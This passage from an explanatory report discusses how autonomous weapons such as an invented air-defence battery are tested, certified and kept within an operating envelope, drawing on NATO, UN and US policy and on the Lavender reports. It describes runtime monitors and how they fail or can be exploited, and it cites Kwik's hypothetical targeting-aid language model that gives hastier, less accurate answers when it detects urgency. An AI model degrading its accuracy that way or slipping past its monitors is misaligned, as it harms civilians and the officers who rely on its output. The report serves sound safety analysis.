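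NATO's AI strategy, adopted in 2021 and revised in 2024, lists reliability as one of six principles of responsible use. Members agreed that AI should have well-defined uses and be tested and assured for those uses throughout its service life. The wording closely resembles the American ethical principle quoted in Directive 3000.09. The 2024 revision also calls for shared facilities and methods for testing AI across the alliance. But NATO doesn't approve its members' weapons, so each country decides what counts as enough evidence. If one ally tested its battery only under its national rules and then placed it under a NATO commander with different rules, the commander would have little evidence about how it would behave under them.

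At the UN talks in 2019, Australia described a different approach, which it called a system of control. It treats testing as one in a series of controls that begins with design and continues through training, rules of engagement and evaluation after use. This connects tests with the orders that troops later receive, but each group of officials may assume that another has caught a fault. The US Army made that mistake when it assumed that Patriot operators would catch misclassifications.

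### The UN talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular arms. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft by the treaty's expert group, says states should conduct legal reviews, and should review later changes that have a "significant impact" on how weapons identify, select or attack targets. States should also make sure they understand the weapons' capabilities and limits through testing, "including realistic simulations of their use in operational environments".

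A separate passage in the December 2025 draft prohibits using a weapon if its users cannot anticipate and limit its effects in an attack as the law requires. This would have made testing hard to avoid, because a state that had never tested its weapon against realistic targets could hardly claim to anticipate those effects.

Campaigners thought the draft's wording was too weak. Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group, reported that some participants objected that the draft only recommended legal reviews, testing and training when it should require them. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that wants a treaty, urged caution about testing based on "realistic simulations" and asked for the word "significant" to be removed.

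There is a good argument for the second request. A state can't be sure that a software change is insignificant until it has tested the new version, so the qualifier could excuse changes whose effects nobody has noticed. But a full legal review of every minor update would overwhelm the lawyers. A state could address much of the problem by replaying recorded encounters after each change and sending the lawyers only the updates that alter the weapon's behaviour. The worry about simulations is also justified, since even a realistic one may omit something like sun glare.

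The expert group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that states including Russia and the United States insisted on changes that weakened it. The final version omits references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability, as well as to design and development. The loss of "reliability" and "traceability" matters most to testers, because they measure reliability by counting failures and need traceability to find the causes. The group's chairman described the report more favourably, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. He said that its measures for reducing risk are based on a requirement that states can understand the weapon's use and expected effects in different circumstances. States could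 hardly meet that requirement without tests.

The wording on legal reviews seems to have become firmer. The December draft used "should", but on the last day Türkiye's delegate listed that paragraph among those that used "must", according to a United Nations machine transcript. Türkiye agreed to the text on the understanding that "must" reflects only each state's existing obligations. It also said that nothing in the report should require countries to share source code or training data. Companies and armed forces have reasons to protect both, but without access to them, other governments would have to trust a country's claim that it had tested its weapon on objects the software had never seen.

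The same transcript records a difference from American policy that affects which weapons need testing. The chairman explained that the UN group's description of a lethal autonomous weapon depends on what a system can do, regardless of its purpose. Under Directive 3000.09, the need for senior review depends largely on how the department intends to use the weapon. Suppose the battery's software has an automatic mode, but troops always run the battery in a mode that waits for the operator's approval. The battery would still be an autonomous weapon under the UN group's description, which is a good reason to test the automatic mode as well, in case someone switches it on by mistake or in an emergency.

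By the time the treaty's review conference met in November, 163 states had supported a UN resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument. The conference instead gave the expert group two more years to develop one and recommend whether it should be binding, as Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes the weaker outcome to opposition from big arms producers such as the United States and Russia. Russia had told a preparatory meeting that existing law was enough and that states should choose their own methods of human control.

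The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a "significant achievement", while the campaigners quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) saw it as another delay. Nothing changes for testers before 2028. The International Committee of the Red Cross wants the eventual instrument to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons, which would require negotiators to agree on how to judge whether a weapon is predictable enough. They could start from the scenarios that the UN's disarmament research institute used in four workshops during the September talks. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, describes these as realistic situations paired with legal questions. Each scenario would still need rules of engagement, sensor data and an agreed list of permitted actions before it could be used as a test.

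## How should test results decide where a system may be used?

An official deciding on the invented battery must specify where it may fire, in what weather and light, at which kinds of target and under which rules of engagement. These limits are the battery's operational envelope. American, British and NATO policies set no maximum error rate, so the official must also choose a standard. The main candidates are a fixed ceiling on prohibited engagements, performance at least as good as that of trained people, task-by-task certification, and an assurance case that combines several kinds of evidence.

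### From a clean test to a month in service

Suppose the battery has completed 299 encounters under weapons tight without a prohibited engagement. That supports a claim that its rate is below 1%, but a rate just under 1% remains possible. If 2,000 protected aircraft (ones that the rules forbid it to attack) come within range in a month, the expected number of wrongful attacks could be as high as:

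2,000 × 1% = 20

Twenty wrongful attacks is an upper limit rather than a forecast. Someone who treated every rate as equally likely before the test would now expect about seven. The battery has only twelve missiles, and the commander would switch it off long before the twentieth wrongful attack. Even so, the official cannot use the test to rule out a wrongful attack in the first few days.

The simplest standard is a fixed ceiling on the rate of wrongful engagements. The ceiling should apply to the highest rate consistent with the test results, because a team that ran only ten encounters without an error could otherwise report a rate of 0%. The standard also needs a limit on missed engagements, because without one, a battery that never fires would pass.

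A ceiling on the rate of wrongful attacks doesn't by itself limit their number, which also depends on how many protected aircraft the system encounters. A rate of 1% could mean 20 wrongful attacks a month at a depot beside a civil air route, but only one at a remote post that sees 100 protected aircraft a month. Officials can instead decide how many wrongful attacks they would tolerate and work out how much testing that requires. To claim that the battery will make fewer than one wrongful attack, on average, in its next N encounters with protected aircraft, testers need about 3N such encounters without a wrongful attack. For the depot, that means about 6,000 encounters to cover a month and 72,000 to cover a year. At 40 encounters a day, the test for a full year would take almost five years.

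### Narrowing the envelope

The official can also reduce the number of protected aircraft the battery meets while it can fire without the operator's approval. Outside the approved envelope, it would refer every decision to the operator. The figures here are invented.

| Where the battery may fire by itself, under weapons tight | Protected aircraft a month | Clean test encounters that count | Highest rate still possible | Wrongful attacks still possible |
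|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole zone, at any time | 2,000 | 299 | 1.0% | 20 |
| By day only | 1,200 | 200 | 1.5% | 18 |
| Outside the air route only | 500 | 220 | 1.4% | 7 |
| Outside the air route, by day, in clear weather | 250 | 150 | 2.0% | 5 |
| The same, after 149 more clean encounters there | 250 | 299 | 1.0% | 2.5 |

Restricting the battery to daylight barely helps. The battery then meets 40% fewer protected aircraft, but the third of test encounters that took place at night no longer count, which leaves weaker evidence about its daytime behaviour. Keeping it out of the air route helps much more, because most of the protected aircraft fly there. Once the official has narrowed where and when the battery may be used, testers should concentrate the remaining test encounters on those places and times.

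An official should base approval of a control status on estimated harm to civilians as well as on violations, because a looser status prohibits fewer attacks. Suppose the battery passes another 299 encounters under weapons free, and the official considers approving that status too. Of the 2,000 aircraft, 300 are light aircraft outside the air route that the camera cannot identify. Weapons free permits attacks on them, so only 1,700 aircraft remain protected and the limit on prohibited engagements falls from 20 to 17. An official who looked only at violations would conclude that weapons free was safer, even though the battery could now shoot down all 300 light aircraft without breaking a rule.

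### Enforcing the envelope

An approval that excludes fog is effective only if something checks the weather before the battery fires. A runtime monitor, which is software that watches a system while it operates and steps in when the system leaves set limits, could do this. Before each launch, it could check the time, the reading from a visibility meter, the target's position, the control status and the software version. If any of these fell outside the approved limits, the monitor would block the launch and refer the decision to the operator.

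The Department of Defense recommends such monitoring during tests and in service, but warns that engineers find it hard to define the safe limits and check them in real time, and that the monitor itself needs testing. Suppose 100 protected aircraft a month pass in fog, and the visibility meter fails to detect fog 2% of the time. Two aircraft a month would encounter the battery in untested conditions. The official has no evidence of how the battery behaves in those conditions, so should add both aircraft to the number of possible wrongful attacks.

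Monitors cannot enforce some limits. A monitor can read a visibility meter, but it cannot reliably exclude "unfamiliar types of aircraft" if it depends on the same classifier that fails to recognise them. An enemy may also learn the limits. If smoke takes the battery outside its envelope, the operator will have to approve every shot during a raid behind a smokescreen. Testers should therefore stage a raid in which the monitor suddenly refers every shot to the operator, and see whether the operator can keep up.

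### Comparing the battery with trained crews

In section 5.6.1 of its guidebook on autonomous systems, the Department of Defense suggests using the proficiency standards for human operators as a minimum for autonomous systems. The department acknowledges that relevant standards may not exist and that experts have to interpret some of those that do. Its tools for applying this method are still in development.

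Suppose trained crews face recordings of the same 299 encounters and make four prohibited engagements, while the battery makes none. To compare their judgement, testers must give both the same information, time and rules. If the crews see only the software's labels, they inherit its mistakes, and if they can't see the camera images, the test mostly measures the value of the camera. A crew with more time could telephone air traffic control before deciding. A crew under weapons free may lawfully fire at aircraft that a battery under weapons tight must not fire at.

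Even a fair comparison may be inconclusive. The crews made all four errors, which favours the battery. But if the crews and the battery were equally good, each error would be equally likely to come from either, and the crews would make all four one time in sixteen. A few hundred more encounters could easily reverse the result.

The official needs a second comparison, in which each side has the equipment and time it would have in service. If real crews can telephone air traffic control and would make only one error, the fact that the battery outperformed crews without a telephone is a poor reason to replace them.

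Matching the error rate of trained crews is a sensible minimum, but it isn't enough. A battery that only equalled the Patriot crews of 2003 would be as likely as they were to shoot down friendly aircraft. Equal error totals can also hide different mistakes, as when crews attack two enemy drones before identifying them and the battery attacks two air ambulances. The battery may also be used more. If a crew can cover 500 of the 2,000 protected aircraft each month and the battery covers them all, the same error rate produces four times as many wrongful attacks.

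### Certification task by task

Armies certify people in stages. A new operator may be allowed first to track aircraft, then to recommend shots, and then to fire. The Department of Defense proposes the same for autonomous systems in section 5.6.2 of the guidebook. Testers break a mission into tasks, set measures such as accuracy and time for each, and certify the system only for tasks it has shown it can do. The battery might be certified to track aircraft at any time and to attack drones by day, while an operator makes every decision at night.

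Unlike a single ceiling, this standard directly produces an operational envelope. It also lets troops use the reliable functions while engineers work on the rest. The department acknowledges that realistic scenarios are expensive to develop and that assessing complex decisions is somewhat subjective.

The battery may still do worse on a whole mission than on the individual tasks it is certified for. If a raid requires five tasks in a row, and the battery does each correctly 99% of the time, it gets all five right only about 95% of the time, assuming its errors are independent. It may also do every task well but fail when switching between them, for example by finishing an attack under weapons free just after the commander has ordered weapons tight. Testers therefore need to run whole missions as well.

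Conn, Assaad and Tessier (2025), in *An Approach for Assessing Autonomous and AI-Enabled Capabilities within Weapons Systems*, argue that officials should assess individual capabilities rather than "autonomous weapons" as a class. Recognising the faces of human targets, for example, worries many more people than planning a robot's path. They want developers to keep a record of each capability's intended uses, known risks, interactions with other capabilities and the training its users need. They take a useful example from aviation, where crash investigators look for causes throughout an aircraft's life, including its design and maintenance as well as its last flight.

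### Forecasting improvement

A manager may want to approve the battery early because it is getting better. Section 5.6.4 of the guidebook describes how to measure such a trend by plotting failures, incorrect decisions or losses of control over time. One common model assumes that total failures grow as a power of the number of test encounters, n:

total failures = a × nᵇ

The system is improving if b is below 1. Suppose the battery makes 10 prohibited engagements in its first 250 encounters and 20 in its first 1,000, while engineers repair faults along the way. Four times as many encounters produced twice as many failures, so b is 0.5. The average rate so far is 2%, but the current rate is b times the average, or 1%. If the trend continued, the battery would reach a rate of 0.1% after about 100,000 encounters in total.

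The forecast is useful because it suggests that the engineers need a new design rather than another year of small repairs. But it would be a bad basis for approval. The Department of Defense warns that a poorly chosen model gives unreliable results and that most models do not account for changes in the environment.

### One set of results, four decisions

The choice of standard can decide the outcome. Applied to the 299 clean encounters, the four candidates might lead to these decisions.

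| Standard | Decision on the battery |
|---|---|
| A ceiling of 0.1% | Refuse, because a rate of up to 1% is still possible |
| At least as good as trained crews | Postpone, because chance could explain the crews' four extra errors |
| Task by task | Approve attacks on drones by day in clear weather, and refer everything else |
| Assurance case | Depends on whether reviewers accept the gaps in the evidence |

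An assurance case can include evidence that the other standards leave out, such as a proof that the zone software is correct. But it has no pass mark, so reviewers may accept a weak test because the argument for it is well written. It is safer to make the ceiling and the human baseline minimum requirements that no argument can override, and to use task results to set the envelope. The assurance case then has to explain why results from the test range should hold at the depot.

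### Lavender

The best-known report of an army approving a targeting tool after checking a sample of its results concerns Lavender, which the Israeli army used in Gaza. Lavender is not an autonomous weapon, because people approved the strikes. But Conn and colleagues note that software that only advises people can also lead to many more civilian deaths, and officials face the same question of what they can approve on the basis of a test result.

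*Lavender*, an investigation by Abraham that +972 Magazine published in April 2024, draws on accounts from six Israeli intelligence officers. It reports that software used by the Israeli army gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred people the software had selected and found that it was right about 90% of the time. About two weeks into the war, the army authorised officers to adopt the software's lists. The officers then typically spent about 20 seconds on each target, only to confirm that he was a man.

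The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) disputes this account. In its reply to the Guardian, it described Lavender as "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence. It denied using any AI system that identifies terrorists or predicts whether someone is one, and said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently. Human Rights Watch (2024) could not document when and where the IDF used such tools, or how far it combined them with other intelligence. *From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day* (2026) points out that the 90% figure has not been independently audited.

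If the officers' account is right, the sample of 300 names was large enough to estimate Lavender's accuracy, since a result of 90% would put the true figure between about 86% and 93%. The problem was treating that figure as grounds for approval. Lavender marked up to 37,000 people at its peak, and if 10% of those labels were wrong, about 3,700 people were on the list by mistake.

The figure also applied only to the threshold in use when the staff drew the sample. One officer told Abraham that on days without enough targets, they attacked people with lower scores. As an invented example, if 90% of the first 20,000 names were correct but only 60% of the next 17,000, accuracy over the whole list would be 76%, and the original check would not reveal the drop.

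It is not clear what counted as correct. Abraham describes the 90% in one place as the share of people who belonged to Hamas, and in another implies it was the share who belonged to its armed wing. The difference matters because belonging to the political movement or working in its government does not make someone a lawful target. A source who worked with the team that trained Lavender said the training data included civil defence workers. If the people who checked the sample used an equally loose definition, they would have marked some civilians as correct results.

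Several other questions lay outside the check altogether:

- whether the person was at home when the bomb fell
- how many other people were in the building
- how many of the software's mistakes the officers caught

Checking that a target was male could catch only the mistakes that involved women. It would miss every case in which a suspect had given his phone to a son, an older brother or some other man, and one officer said that most of Lavender's errors arose this way.

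The same 90% accuracy could be acceptable for a different use. The army maintains that analysts investigated each person from scratch. If so, Lavender only gave them leads, and a lead that is wrong one time in ten does little damage if the investigation is thorough. An approval should therefore specify what people will do with the output, and it should lapse if they do less than that.

### Retesting after a change

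An approval also depends on the conditions of the test. When any of those conditions change, testers have to work out which results still hold.

| Change to the battery or its surroundings | Results that may no longer hold | What to test again |
|---|---|---|
| New zone software | Behaviour near the boundary | Every point along the boundary, and all recorded encounters |
| Retrained classifier | Every result that depended on a label | New encounters with each protected type of aircraft |
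| New camera | Classifier results and the match with the simulator | Live flights in each kind of light and weather |
| Enemy drones that imitate light aircraft | Missed engagements and false alarms | Encounters based on the enemy's recent flights |
| New rule protecting a hospital | Expected behaviour near the hospital | The same encounters with new labels |

Suppose testers replay 5,000 recorded encounters through the old and new versions of the software, and the battery's action differs in 12. Experts need to review only those 12. If the new version attacks a protected aircraft in any of them, it should go back to the engineers. If no actions differ, the result is reassuring but limited, because the recordings contain only situations the battery has already encountered. The recordings are also little help in testing a new camera, which would have produced different images.

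The record that Conn and colleagues propose would make this work easier. It shows how each capability depends on the others, so engineers could see that a new camera affects the classifier and the debris forecast but not the zone check. The record also needs updating when troops find a new use for a weapon, which may happen without any change that an engineer would notice.

### Learning from incidents

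Some faults will appear only in service. Kwik's 2025 Asser Institute paper, *Iterative Assessment for Military Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems*, gives two hypothetical cases. In one, autonomous drones kill several civilians because a pattern on the region's traditional clothing, seen from a particular angle, causes the software to misidentify them. The testers had included typical local dress, but not from that angle. In the other, a language model that helps officers analyse targets detects urgency in their writing and gives them faster but less accurate answers.

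Kwik accepts that nobody could reasonably have foreseen either fault and that the first deaths may have been genuine accidents, but argues that the later ones are different. Several platoons reported similar incidents with the drones, and the language model went on misidentifying targets for a month until an outside organisation published a report. Kwik holds that once a fault has appeared and an army can know about it, the spirit of the law of armed conflict requires the army to take every feasible step to stop it happening again. Kwik proposes repeating the weapon's legal review as evidence arrives, and revising how troops use the weapon while it is deployed. He does not claim that existing law strictly requires this system. Much of it already appears in military doctrine, as Kwik admits, but armies find it harder to apply consistently.

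Updating the average rate of prohibited engagements after an incident is not enough, because the average can hide a higher rate in particular conditions. Suppose the battery meets 800 protected aircraft in its first weeks of service and wrongly attacks one, an air ambulance in rain. Together with the 299 clean test encounters, that is one prohibited engagement in 1,099. The highest rate consistent with these results falls from 1% to about 0.43%, so the battery looks safer than it did before the accident. But if only nine of those aircraft were ambulances in rain, it attacked one in nine of them. With so few cases, the true rate for such ambulances could be anything from under 1% to nearly 50%.

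The official should remove rain from the envelope at once. If 30 identical batteries together meet ten ambulances in rain every day, and each ambulance has a one-in-nine chance of being attacked, the batteries will wrongfully attack about one ambulance a day. A new limit in the runtime monitors could protect those ambulances within hours, long before engineers retrain the classifier. Restoring permission to fire in rain should take longer, because it needs new tests.

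All this depends on troops reporting what happens, including the wrongful attacks that operators stopped, and finding out what they hit. IEMed (2025), a yearbook on Mediterranean affairs, lists a lack of assessments after operations among the concerns raised about Israel's targeting tools. Without such assessments, an army can go on using its original accuracy figure for the rest of a war.

### Can any test be enough?

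Critics of autonomous weapons argue that no amount of testing can certify a legal judgement. Whether an attack is lawful may depend on the target's military value that day or on who has just entered the building. Testers can only score such decisions against the opinions of a panel, and the cases that matter most are those on which its members disagree. Human Rights Watch adds that the law presumes people are civilians, whereas suspicion scoring makes some of them targets because of patterns in their data, such as repeated changes of phone or address, an objection that better accuracy would not remove.

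Test results can also make bad decisions look respectable. Ben Daniel (2026) argues in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* that AI made mass bombardment look like thousands of legally defensible decisions. An official certificate of 90% accuracy could have the same effect, especially if few people relying on it knew what the 90% measured.

These objections are convincing for weapons that would choose among people or weigh civilian deaths against a military gain. They are weaker for a battery that shoots at drones over open ground, because testers can check both its zone and its labels against ground truth. Even there, a test cannot show that the battery would decide well in a situation nobody foresaw, so the envelope has to exclude as many of those situations as possible.

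By contrast, Ronald Arkin, who led the work on the ethical governor, has long argued that machines could reduce civilian harm because a robot need not shoot first to save itself and doesn't act out of fear or revenge. One of the officers who spoke to Abraham similarly said that he trusted a statistical mechanism far more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier.

The claim is plausible, and critics don't rebut it by comparing machines with a perfect soldier, because it is about how machines would perform compared with real people under stress. But nobody has yet published a fair comparison. The reports from Gaza also suggest that a calm machine is not enough, because a machine that perfectly followed the rules people set there would still kill many people. People chose the score that made someone a target, and according to Abraham's sources, they also permitted the deaths of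 up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant.

Officials who want faster approval point out that delay also harms people, and the "risk of inaction" reports that Hegseth introduced rest on the same reasoning. If drones are hitting the depot every week, soldiers may die during three more months of tests. But over those three months, the battery could make up to 60 wrongful attacks if used in the whole zone, compared with seven or eight in the narrowest envelope with the extra tests.

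The official seldom has to choose between full autonomy now and no defence. The battery could start work immediately, with an operator approving every shot, while it builds the record of simulated firing that Porter and colleagues recommend.
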